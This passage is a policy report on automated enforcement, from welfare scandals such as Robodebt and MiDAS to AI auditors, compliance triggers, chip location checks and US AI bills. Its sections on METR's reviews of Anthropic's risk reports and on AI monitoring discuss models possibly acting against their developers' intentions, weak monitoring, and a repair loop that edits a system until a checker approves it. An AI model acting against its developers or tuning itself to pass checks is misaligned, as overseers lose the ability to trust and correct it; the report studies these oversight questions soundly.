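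Reviewers can also make a good system worse. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants making predictions could choose help from an algorithm or an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to accept its answer. Letting them adjust the answer raised that by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their predictions became less accurate. An agency could therefore gain people's confidence by adding a reviewer while making worse decisions. A reviewer is more useful when the software follows a bad rule, as Robodebt's did.

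Public trust also depends on what people hear about a system's weaknesses. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the UK read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some texts described human officials, some described AI and its benefits, and others added a warning that the state would become dependent on AI, that AI decisions would be hard to challenge, or that they would be hard to understand.

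| Text | Effect on trust in government | Sense of losing control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Baseline | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | Up 0.5 points | About 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and a warning | Below baseline | About 5.4 |

Even a flattering description of AI left people feeling less in control. After reading a warning, between 66 and 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI. They answered immediately afterwards, so the experiment shows how effective criticism can be, not people's everyday views. The result for decisions that are hard to challenge contrasts with Dong and colleagues' finding that offering an appeal had no significant effect on people's preferences. Agencies may lose more trust by lacking an appeal process than they gain by advertising one.

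### Who stops a system

Robodebt partly supports the claim that the people a system harms most are the ones who stop it, since two people with disputed debts took the government to court. The Dutch parents also fought back, with help from a lawyer, reporters and a few MPs. But in Michigan, agency staff and federal officials helped end the automatic fraud findings. Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected without success, and banks led the campaign against a reporting plan that had harmed nobody.

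The people harmed most are often poorly placed to fight back. *Robodebt*, by the public policy scholar Donald Moynihan, describes a website that showed people a long document in legal language with a "Next" button at the bottom. The document said that clicking the button meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it, but many people clicked because they were looking for a way to object.

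A search for cancelled systems also found that the accused rarely act alone. Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They found 61 and studied 12 of them in detail, including MiDAS and Robodebt, for which they interviewed 23 people. They recorded these reasons for cancellation:

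| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

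The numbers add up to 147, an average of 2.4 reasons per system. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to half of the cancellations, but this category covers whether a system did what officials wanted, which can differ from whether it accused the right people. "Legal action" includes more than lawsuits, since nine of the 19 cases were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing. In the court cases, most plaintiffs were either people harmed by a system, who often sued as a group, or organisations such as unions and civil liberties groups.

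Governments stopped 31 of the 61 systems only after putting them into use. Of those, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

### Why officials missed the harm

Moynihan, Morten Hybschmann, Kathryn Gimborys, Scott Loudin and Will McClellan have written about why Australian officials kept Robodebt going. Moynihan calls fraud prevention a "blind spot" and attributes the scheme to a "clawback logic", the drive to recover money the state believes it has wrongly paid out. Officials judged Robodebt by gross savings, with little regard for accuracy, so a false debt counted as a success if somebody paid it.

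Criticism then looked like an obstacle to recovering the money. Compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, months before the full launch, but their managers dismissed the reports. Ministers blurred the difference between an overpayment and fraud. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, warned on television that people might "end up in prison". ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, concludes that those involved focused mainly on repairing the budget and enforcing welfare rules.

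This account also fits the Dutch benefits department, which had its own savings target. It explains less about the two Australian officials whom the anti-corruption commission found to have misled colleagues or the Ombudsman, because people who conceal a legal problem have already noticed it.

Moynihan also argues that politicians underestimate the political risks of failed automation. He cites the fall of the Dutch government, but that government's largest party gained a seat at the next election. If politicians expect voters to forgive them, they may understand the political risk and simply not care about the harm. His practical advice is sounder. He recommends testing a system before using it widely, listening to the staff who run it, and making sure that an automatic decision to take something away triggers a second review.

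### Limits of the comparison

Famous failures are over-represented in this field. Gilman's (2026) article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* on the harms of automated welfare decisions focuses on Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that governments had stopped or banned, and acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Few governments publish a register of the automated systems they use, so nobody can say whether the 61 systems on the list are a large or small share of the total.

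Researchers rarely study automated enforcement systems that work without controversy. The IRS, for example, matches wages on tax returns with employers' reports every year, and hardly anyone protests. Thousands of similar systems might run without trouble. The cases above disprove a rule such as "only inaccurate systems provoke a backlash", but they cannot show how often accurate or inaccurate systems provoke one.

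Survey results also go out of date. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in two waves about decisions such as loans, hiring and releasing prisoners, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen.

Motives are harder still to establish, because the evidence is mostly what people say in public. A government may call a system ineffective to avoid admitting it was unlawful, and this would inflate the count for ineffectiveness at the top of Redden's table. Drivers also give reasons that suit them. In Steinbach and colleagues' focus groups, some justified speeding by playing down its consequences or arguing that it was safer than obeying the limit.

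## AI as auditor and compliance monitor

An AI auditor examines records, software or another AI system and judges whether they meet a standard. It can do this once or run continuously as a compliance monitor, like the logging device in a truck. Most of the systems in the earlier cases did one narrow job, such as comparing two income figures or timing a car. An AI model can read a company's entire safety file, look for gaps and write up its conclusions, so it could check compliance with rules that no camera or matching program can handle.

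### What is in use and what is proposed

Companies already use AI to prepare evidence of their own compliance. According to Ohm's *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Meta was reportedly about to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments that year. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models and includes a review of that assessment by its model Claude. The report also describes automated monitoring of how the company uses its models internally.

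Regulators use AI to sort cases. The IRS, for example, uses it to score tax returns for risk. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Those totals cover every purpose, so they do not show how many of the systems look for rule-breaking. Some legal scholars suggest that a company's compliance software could one day query a regulator's software and get guidance almost instantly.

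AI developers also use AI to test other systems, for example by having one model search for flaws in another. Assessment by outsiders still depends largely on people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot in early 2026 to assess the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

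Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose automating the whole compliance process. Software called the Inspector would check an AI system against the law, and a program called the Mechanic would fix any breach and rerun the Inspector until the system passed. They argue that manual checks are too slow, because a large AI system may have changed by the time a human team finishes assessing it. Manual checks are also expensive. One estimate they cite puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to 17 percent of a system's total cost.

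The Inspector would need complete, current and verified information. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying data a company cannot show to outsiders is still an unsolved problem. The repair loop is also weak because it edits a system until a checker approves it, which guarantees only the checker's approval. Truck drivers' logs similarly improved, but crashes did not fall.

### Automatability triggers

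A rule on AI can burden firms before anyone knows which precautions work, or come too late to prevent harm. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, suggest a compromise in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once software could do most of the work of complying with it. They call this condition an automatability trigger.

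Many laws and proposals limit the burden by covering only models trained with a very large amount of computing, often more than 10²⁶ operations. That much computing cost roughly $100 million when the threshold was proposed in 2023. Such a threshold spares small firms but doesn't limit what a covered firm must spend. A trigger would cap the cost for every firm, and software companies would know that a market for compliance tools was coming.

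O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the idea with a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models' weights without authorisation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The bill would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that either raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or halved the cost of doing so. Experts now assess these effects largely by hand, which a big company can afford more easily than a small one.

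The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test could flag no more than 1 percent of the models the law did not cover and miss no more than 1 percent of those it did. It would have to be available to all covered firms on fair terms for at most $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary people could easily check. The numbers are illustrative, but they are strict enough to be worth testing.

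Suppose 1,000 models take a test that just meets these limits, and five of them are dangerous enough for the law to cover. The average results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Not dangerous | 9.95 | 985.05 | 995 |
| Total | 14.9 | 985.1 | 1,000 |

The test would produce about five correct flags and ten wrong ones, a precision of about 33 percent. That would be acceptable if experts then examined the 15 flagged models by hand, since they would have 985 fewer to look at. If a flag alone were enough to block an export, the law would stop two harmless models for every dangerous one.

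Requiring a second test with the same error rates to confirm each flag would reduce the ten wrong flags to an average of 0.1, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. Two tests built on the same underlying model might well make the same mistakes. Requiring both tests to agree would also roughly double the chance of missing a dangerous model, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

Officials would struggle to show that any test met the 1 percent limit on missed models. A test with a true miss rate of 1 percent would catch *n* dangerous models in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 299. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate was below 1 percent, officials would therefore need the test to catch 299 known dangerous models without a miss, but only five exist in the example. They could use less dangerous stand-ins, but the results would show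 only how well the test detected the stand-ins.

A cautious Secretary might therefore never activate the rule, while a less cautious one might activate it on thin evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a rule into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the software to detect them. A legislature could reduce that danger by setting a date for the rule to take effect anyway, and could provide public money to help small firms pay for manual evaluations.

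Triggers would also make a government set acceptable error rates and measure actual ones before enforcing anything, a benefit that gets little emphasis in the original proposal. Michigan's unemployment agency took neither step before MiDAS began issuing fraud findings.

### A safe harbour for approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier also consider rewarding firms that use compliance software approved by the regulator. These firms might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. Under the strongest version, proper use of an approved tool would be conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits.

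A firm would lose this protection, known as a safe harbour, if it gave the software incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it. The regulator would also need to be confident that the tools achieved the intended safety results in practice. O'Keefe and Frazier would prefer several competing vendors, because a single vendor could charge high prices.

Competition among monitoring vendors lowers prices, but it can also reward leniency when the monitored firm is the customer. In the United States, for example, some vendors allegedly falsified truck logs for their customers. A regulator could keep several vendors but assign one to each firm and pay them all from a common fee.

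Honest carriers bore costs when the regulator revoked approval of their devices, which is also an argument for a safe harbour. A firm that relied in good faith on an approved tool should not pay a penalty because the regulator was wrong to approve it.

A legal presumption that an auditing tool's verdict is correct seems better if challengers can rebut it. If the law treated the verdict as conclusive and the tool missed a dangerous model, people harmed by that model could not sue the developer for negligence, even with good evidence that the verdict was wrong.

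### Would compliance cost almost nothing?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will reduce compliance costs so close to zero that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". He reasons that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, such as interpreting rules, summarising documents and writing reports, and that AI models are already good at these tasks. He goes through the EU AI Act and finds that software could do at least part of every supposedly burdensome task.

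He also cites a copyright case in Hamburg. Website owners could forbid certain automated copying only in a "machine readable" form, which many commentators had associated with a special file for web crawlers. The trial court accepted that ordinary written terms of service could qualify, because AI models can now read them. The reasoning suggests that as software becomes more capable, courts may expect companies to use it to meet their obligations.

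Ohm defines compliance costs narrowly, counting paperwork and the judgment that goes into it but not the changes in behaviour or design that a rule requires. He also accepts that running AI agents costs money, and that software cannot fully automate a duty to consult the public or put a decision before a board. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the costs that remain after automation to be larger than Ohm does. Their example is a rule that makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, because software cannot shorten the wait.

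Much of the opposition to automated enforcement has come from costs that Ohm leaves out, such as fines and lost pay. Ontario's drivers had no forms to fill in, but they objected to speeding fines. Electronic logs reduced truckers' paperwork but also cut their hours of paid driving. Even if AI made compliance paperwork free, an AI company would still have a strong reason to oppose a rule that delayed a profitable model.

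Ohm argues that if AI makes too many mistakes for routine compliance work, as skeptics claim, that is a reason to regulate it more strictly. That may be so, but the stricter rules would then have to work without cheap compliance. He is more persuasive when he warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write laws too complicated for people to understand, so that someone accused of breaking one would need software to find out what they had done wrong.

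### Caputo's limits and three legal devices

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with expert agencies that legislators and judges struggle to understand. Caputo argues that people should delegate tasks to AI for specific, limited purposes and with clear guidance. For example, an AI system might propose when a company should run a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and military use of autonomous AI, may be too important to delegate without close human direction. Caputo would also require AI systems to give reasons and take account of public comments.

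In his 2026 article, he is most optimistic about using AI for large numbers of similar cases under fairly definite rules, such as benefit claims. He is least optimistic about conflicts of values, where software can make a political choice look technical. MiDAS and Robodebt both failed at the kind of work he considers most suitable for AI. He would answer that an agency can estimate its error rate in such work by checking a sample of cases, which neither agency did properly before making accusations.

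Caputo proposes three legal devices for government agencies that use AI. One is a dossier on each system, which would become part of the official record that courts review. The dossier would state what the system decides, whether a person reviews the results, where its data comes from, how often it errs for different groups, and who is responsible for it. It would also log every change to the system. People challenging a decision could point to gaps in the dossier.

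Another measure would require the agency to give notice, explain the expected effects and update the dossier after a material change to a model. A change would be material if it substantially altered who won or lost, which factors drove the results or how different groups fared. Minor adjustments would need only a log entry.

Finally, courts would practise what he calls deference to audit. If an agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. They would be more sceptical if the agency had skipped this work. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

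Applied to the earlier cases, and stretched in places to cover simpler software and private vendors, the devices would have had mixed results:

| Failure | Dossier | New process after a change | Deference to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS's fraud findings | Likely to expose the error rate | Only if replacing examiners counted as a change | Useful only to claimants who reached court |
| Robodebt's averaging | Would depend on honest officials | Likely to force disclosure | Could have protected the scheme |
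| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | No help, as people made the rule | No help | No help |
| Dutch risk model's use of nationality | Likely to expose it | No help | Sceptical review likely |
| IRS audit disparity | Would expose it if the IRS estimated race | No help | Might prompt the IRS to measure it |
| Chicago's short yellow lights | Might record the rule | Likely to catch the 77,000 extra tickets | Little help |
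| Falsified truck logs | Would depend on vendors' data | Little help | Independent testing might catch some |

The requirement for new process has the strongest record in the table, relative to how simple it is. Robodebt turned averaging from a last resort into the usual method, and Chicago began accepting violations it had previously rejected. In both cases officials changed the effective rule without changing the law. A duty to announce the expected effects would have made these changes hard to hide.

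Deferring to a weak audit could do harm. Australian ministers defended Robodebt for two years with an Ombudsman's report that did not address whether the scheme was lawful. A court that deferred to a similar audit might have delayed the scheme's end. Caputo's presumption would cover only the technical side, so judges would still have to decide the legal question. But people without a lawyer might never get a judge to decide it.

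None of the devices would have saved Ontario's speed cameras, which already did what the city had said they would. Caputo also writes that his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of AI systems, because the dossier would then become one more layer of paperwork.

### How reliable are AI auditors?

Auditors, like researchers, have to gather evidence and pick out what matters. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none completed any task to the standard it applies to employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

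That preference matters if a company uses a model to write its safety file and a regulator uses the same model to judge it. Epoch did not test auditing, so we don't know how large the problem is there. Still, a regulator has good reason to use a different model from the company's and to have people re-grade a sample.

The results are also improving quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. If a legislature wrote current error rates into a permanent rule, the rule would soon be out of date.

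Human auditors of AI have a different problem, getting access to evidence. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

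For that review, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over their published risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information. In METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the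 evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check that evidence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a government.

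METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These findings count against the charge that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently, but METR still cannot compel the company to act on criticism or hand over documents. Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt, by contrast, could demand evidence.

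### What transfers to AI developers

The welfare scandals involved many people with little money and no lawyer. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they have lawyers, engineers and direct contact with officials. If a regulator wrongly flags one of their models, the company will know within hours and can explain the error. Mass false accusation is therefore less of a danger here than it was in welfare, and missed violations are a greater concern.

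A simple calculation shows how much the balance can shift. Let *q* be the probability that a case is a real violation, *A* the harm from wrongly flagging it and *M* the harm from missing it. Flagging the case does less expected harm than ignoring it when:

*q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a false fraud finding does $10,000 of harm to a welfare claimant, while a missed overpayment costs the state $2,000. The agency should then accuse someone only when it is more than 83 percent sure. If wrongly flagging an AI model costs $1 million in delay and extra testing, while missing a dangerous one costs $1 billion, the regulator should investigate whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. Two of every three flags are wrong in O'Keefe and Frazier's example. With these figures, that error rate would be unacceptable for welfare but reasonable for advanced AI.

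Marino and Lane also consider it worse to pass an AI system that breaks the law than to flag one that complies. They call a missed violation a "false positive", the reverse of the usual meaning in enforcement. But their argument is weaker for smaller developers. A rule that applies once computing costs reach $10 million could cover start-ups that cannot easily afford a $1 million delay. These start-ups would need cheap, quick reviews of disputed flags.

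The other main difference is dependence on company data. Robodebt's victims could point to payslips that the department had ignored, but an AI regulator may see only what the developer chooses to show it. Regulators elsewhere already have this difficulty. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found that British and EU rules on online platforms, personal data, finance and AI all relied on firms to identify and control their own risks. In its first review of online platforms' risk assessments, the British regulator Ofcom found that many left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment.

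An AI tool that reads such filings can spot a missing section, but it cannot tell whether a complete, well-written filing is true. Tax agencies deal with this problem by getting a second record from a bank or an employer. Reed and colleagues want regulators to draw on the whole AI supply chain, because the firms that build, adapt and use a system each know different things about it. They aim to divide responsibility more fairly, but a regulator could also compare this information with the developer's own account.

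### When the rule reaches users

Some rules for AI companies will affect their customers. A government might require developers to check users' identities, or to suspend accounts that seem to be using a model for crime. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 10,000 of them misuse it. A detector that catches 95 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would produce 9,500 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones. If the service suspended everyone flagged, more than nine in ten of the suspended users would be innocent.

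Like Michigan's claimants, these users would be scattered and unsure what they had done. If the law fined the company for each offender it missed but not for wrongful suspensions, the company would save money by suspending people on slight suspicion.

Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious than losing unemployment benefits, but someone who depends on AI for work could lose their job as a result. Caputo notes that agencies must follow procedural rules when they distribute essential benefits, and suggests that people may eventually need enforceable rights to computing power. As a smaller first step, a government could require companies to state the specific reason for a suspension, have a person review it quickly, and publish how many suspensions they reverse. It could also require an alternative to facial recognition for identity checks, like the one the IRS eventually offered.

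### Where inspectors are too few

The alternative to automated enforcement is often no enforcement. Inspectors stop few trucks, and the IRS audits few tax returns. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and AI companies use AI to write more code and documents than any such team could read.

Software can help a great deal here even if its precision is low. Suppose an AI company produces 10,000 incident logs a week, 20 of which record something serious, and a regulator's staff can read 300. If they choose logs at random, they will find fewer than one serious incident a week on average. An AI monitor that catches 80 percent of serious incidents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other logs would give them about 216 to read, 16 of them serious. About 93 percent of the flags would be wrong, but a wrong flag would do no more than take up a few minutes of an inspector's time.

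Using AI to flag possible violations works only if a flag leads to nothing more than a closer look. Inspectors also need enough time to read the logs themselves and the authority to overrule the software. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI system's recommendations may start approving them automatically. To detect this, Caputo suggests tracking how often each official overrules the software and how quickly they approve its recommendations. For high-stakes decisions, he would require officials to write down their own reasons.

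The regulator would still have to find out what the software missed. In the example, the staff could use their spare time to read 84 randomly chosen unflagged logs a week. Since only about four of the 9,784 unflagged logs would be serious, they would find roughly two missed incidents a year.

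## Who organises against the monitoring of AI companies and chips

The chip industry has lobbied against the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. The bill is the proposal closest to a compliance monitor built into a product. A chip's location is easier to check from outside than a company's logs, which a regulator relies on the company to keep honestly. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. AI developers have fought some bills that would let outsiders inspect their models, and drafted others themselves.

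### How a timing signal locates a chip

American export controls restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by routing chips through other countries. To check that a chip is where its buyer promised, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, and light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, then:

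distance ≤ 300*t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* km

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, buys chips, and a server in nearby Singapore measures how long they take to reply. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds must be within 450 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. If a busy network added 5 milliseconds to the reply from Johor, the chip could be up to 1,200 km away, which still rules out China.

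Delay can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a smuggler cannot fake a nearby location by interfering with the network. A relay in Johor wouldn't help a smuggler whose chip is in Shenzhen, because the relay lacks the chip's key and has to forward the number to the chip. But a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a decoy, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

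A late or missing reply does not prove smuggling, since the chip may just be switched off. Suppose 10,000 of a million exported chips are in China and fail the check, and 2 percent of the others fail for innocent reasons. Then 19,800 of the 29,800 failures would be innocent, and a failure would correctly indicate smuggling only about 34 percent of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding where to send an inspector, but not for fining anyone.

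The check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent the Johor data centre's computing power over the internet, and every chip would still pass the check. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the representatives who introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

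The committee's version does not require timing signals. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared it with the original:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
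| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the study supports them | Optional, up to two years after the study |

Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also objects to requiring only "periodic" audits, because a data centre operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

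The reporting duty partly reverses the burden of proof. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A missing confirmation would lead only to a report, not straight to a penalty as silence did in Michigan.

### Nvidia's objections and China's questions

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Rep. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this".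 Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips were in. A year later, Nvidia began requiring cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, IANS reported.

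The change came during a scandal over exports. At hearings in early December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said he had not known that the company Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Brazil's government similarly found it much easier to monitor fintechs after police raided one. Nvidia's decision also weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible, though a company may still reasonably prefer software it controls to a mechanism the government chooses.

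In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding them would give hackers a way in.

### California and New York settle for disclosure

The first big fight over monitoring AI developers concerned SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After amendments it had asked for, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The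 legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their advice to turn another bill, SB 53, into a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill. A requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was removed before the final vote, so California officials learn mostly what the companies choose to report.

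New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has since passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

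Developers accepted disclosure more readily than inspection. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which required independent audits, and later signed SB 53 after its audit requirement had been removed. Some of the objections to SB 1047 concerned its liability and shutdown rules, so the different outcomes are not simply evidence that companies feared what an auditor would find.

### Overriding the states, and the money behind it

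Opponents of state AI laws also tried to get the federal government to override them. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026)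 considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

Campaign money followed the same division. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and says it raised $125 million that year. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First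 Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican.

These sums were raised or pledged, and are not totals spent on the midterms, but they show that AI companies and their investors financed both sides. The money did not bring opponents of state laws a quick victory. A month after the midterms, none of the three main AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Campaign spending may still affect how the new Congress votes on these bills.

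### The federal bills of December 2026

The three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who would do the testing. The table also includes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

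| | Who tests the models | When the government could stop a model | State laws | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release needs approval | Stronger ones survive | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
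| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous, though with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive | Trahan, without Obernolte |
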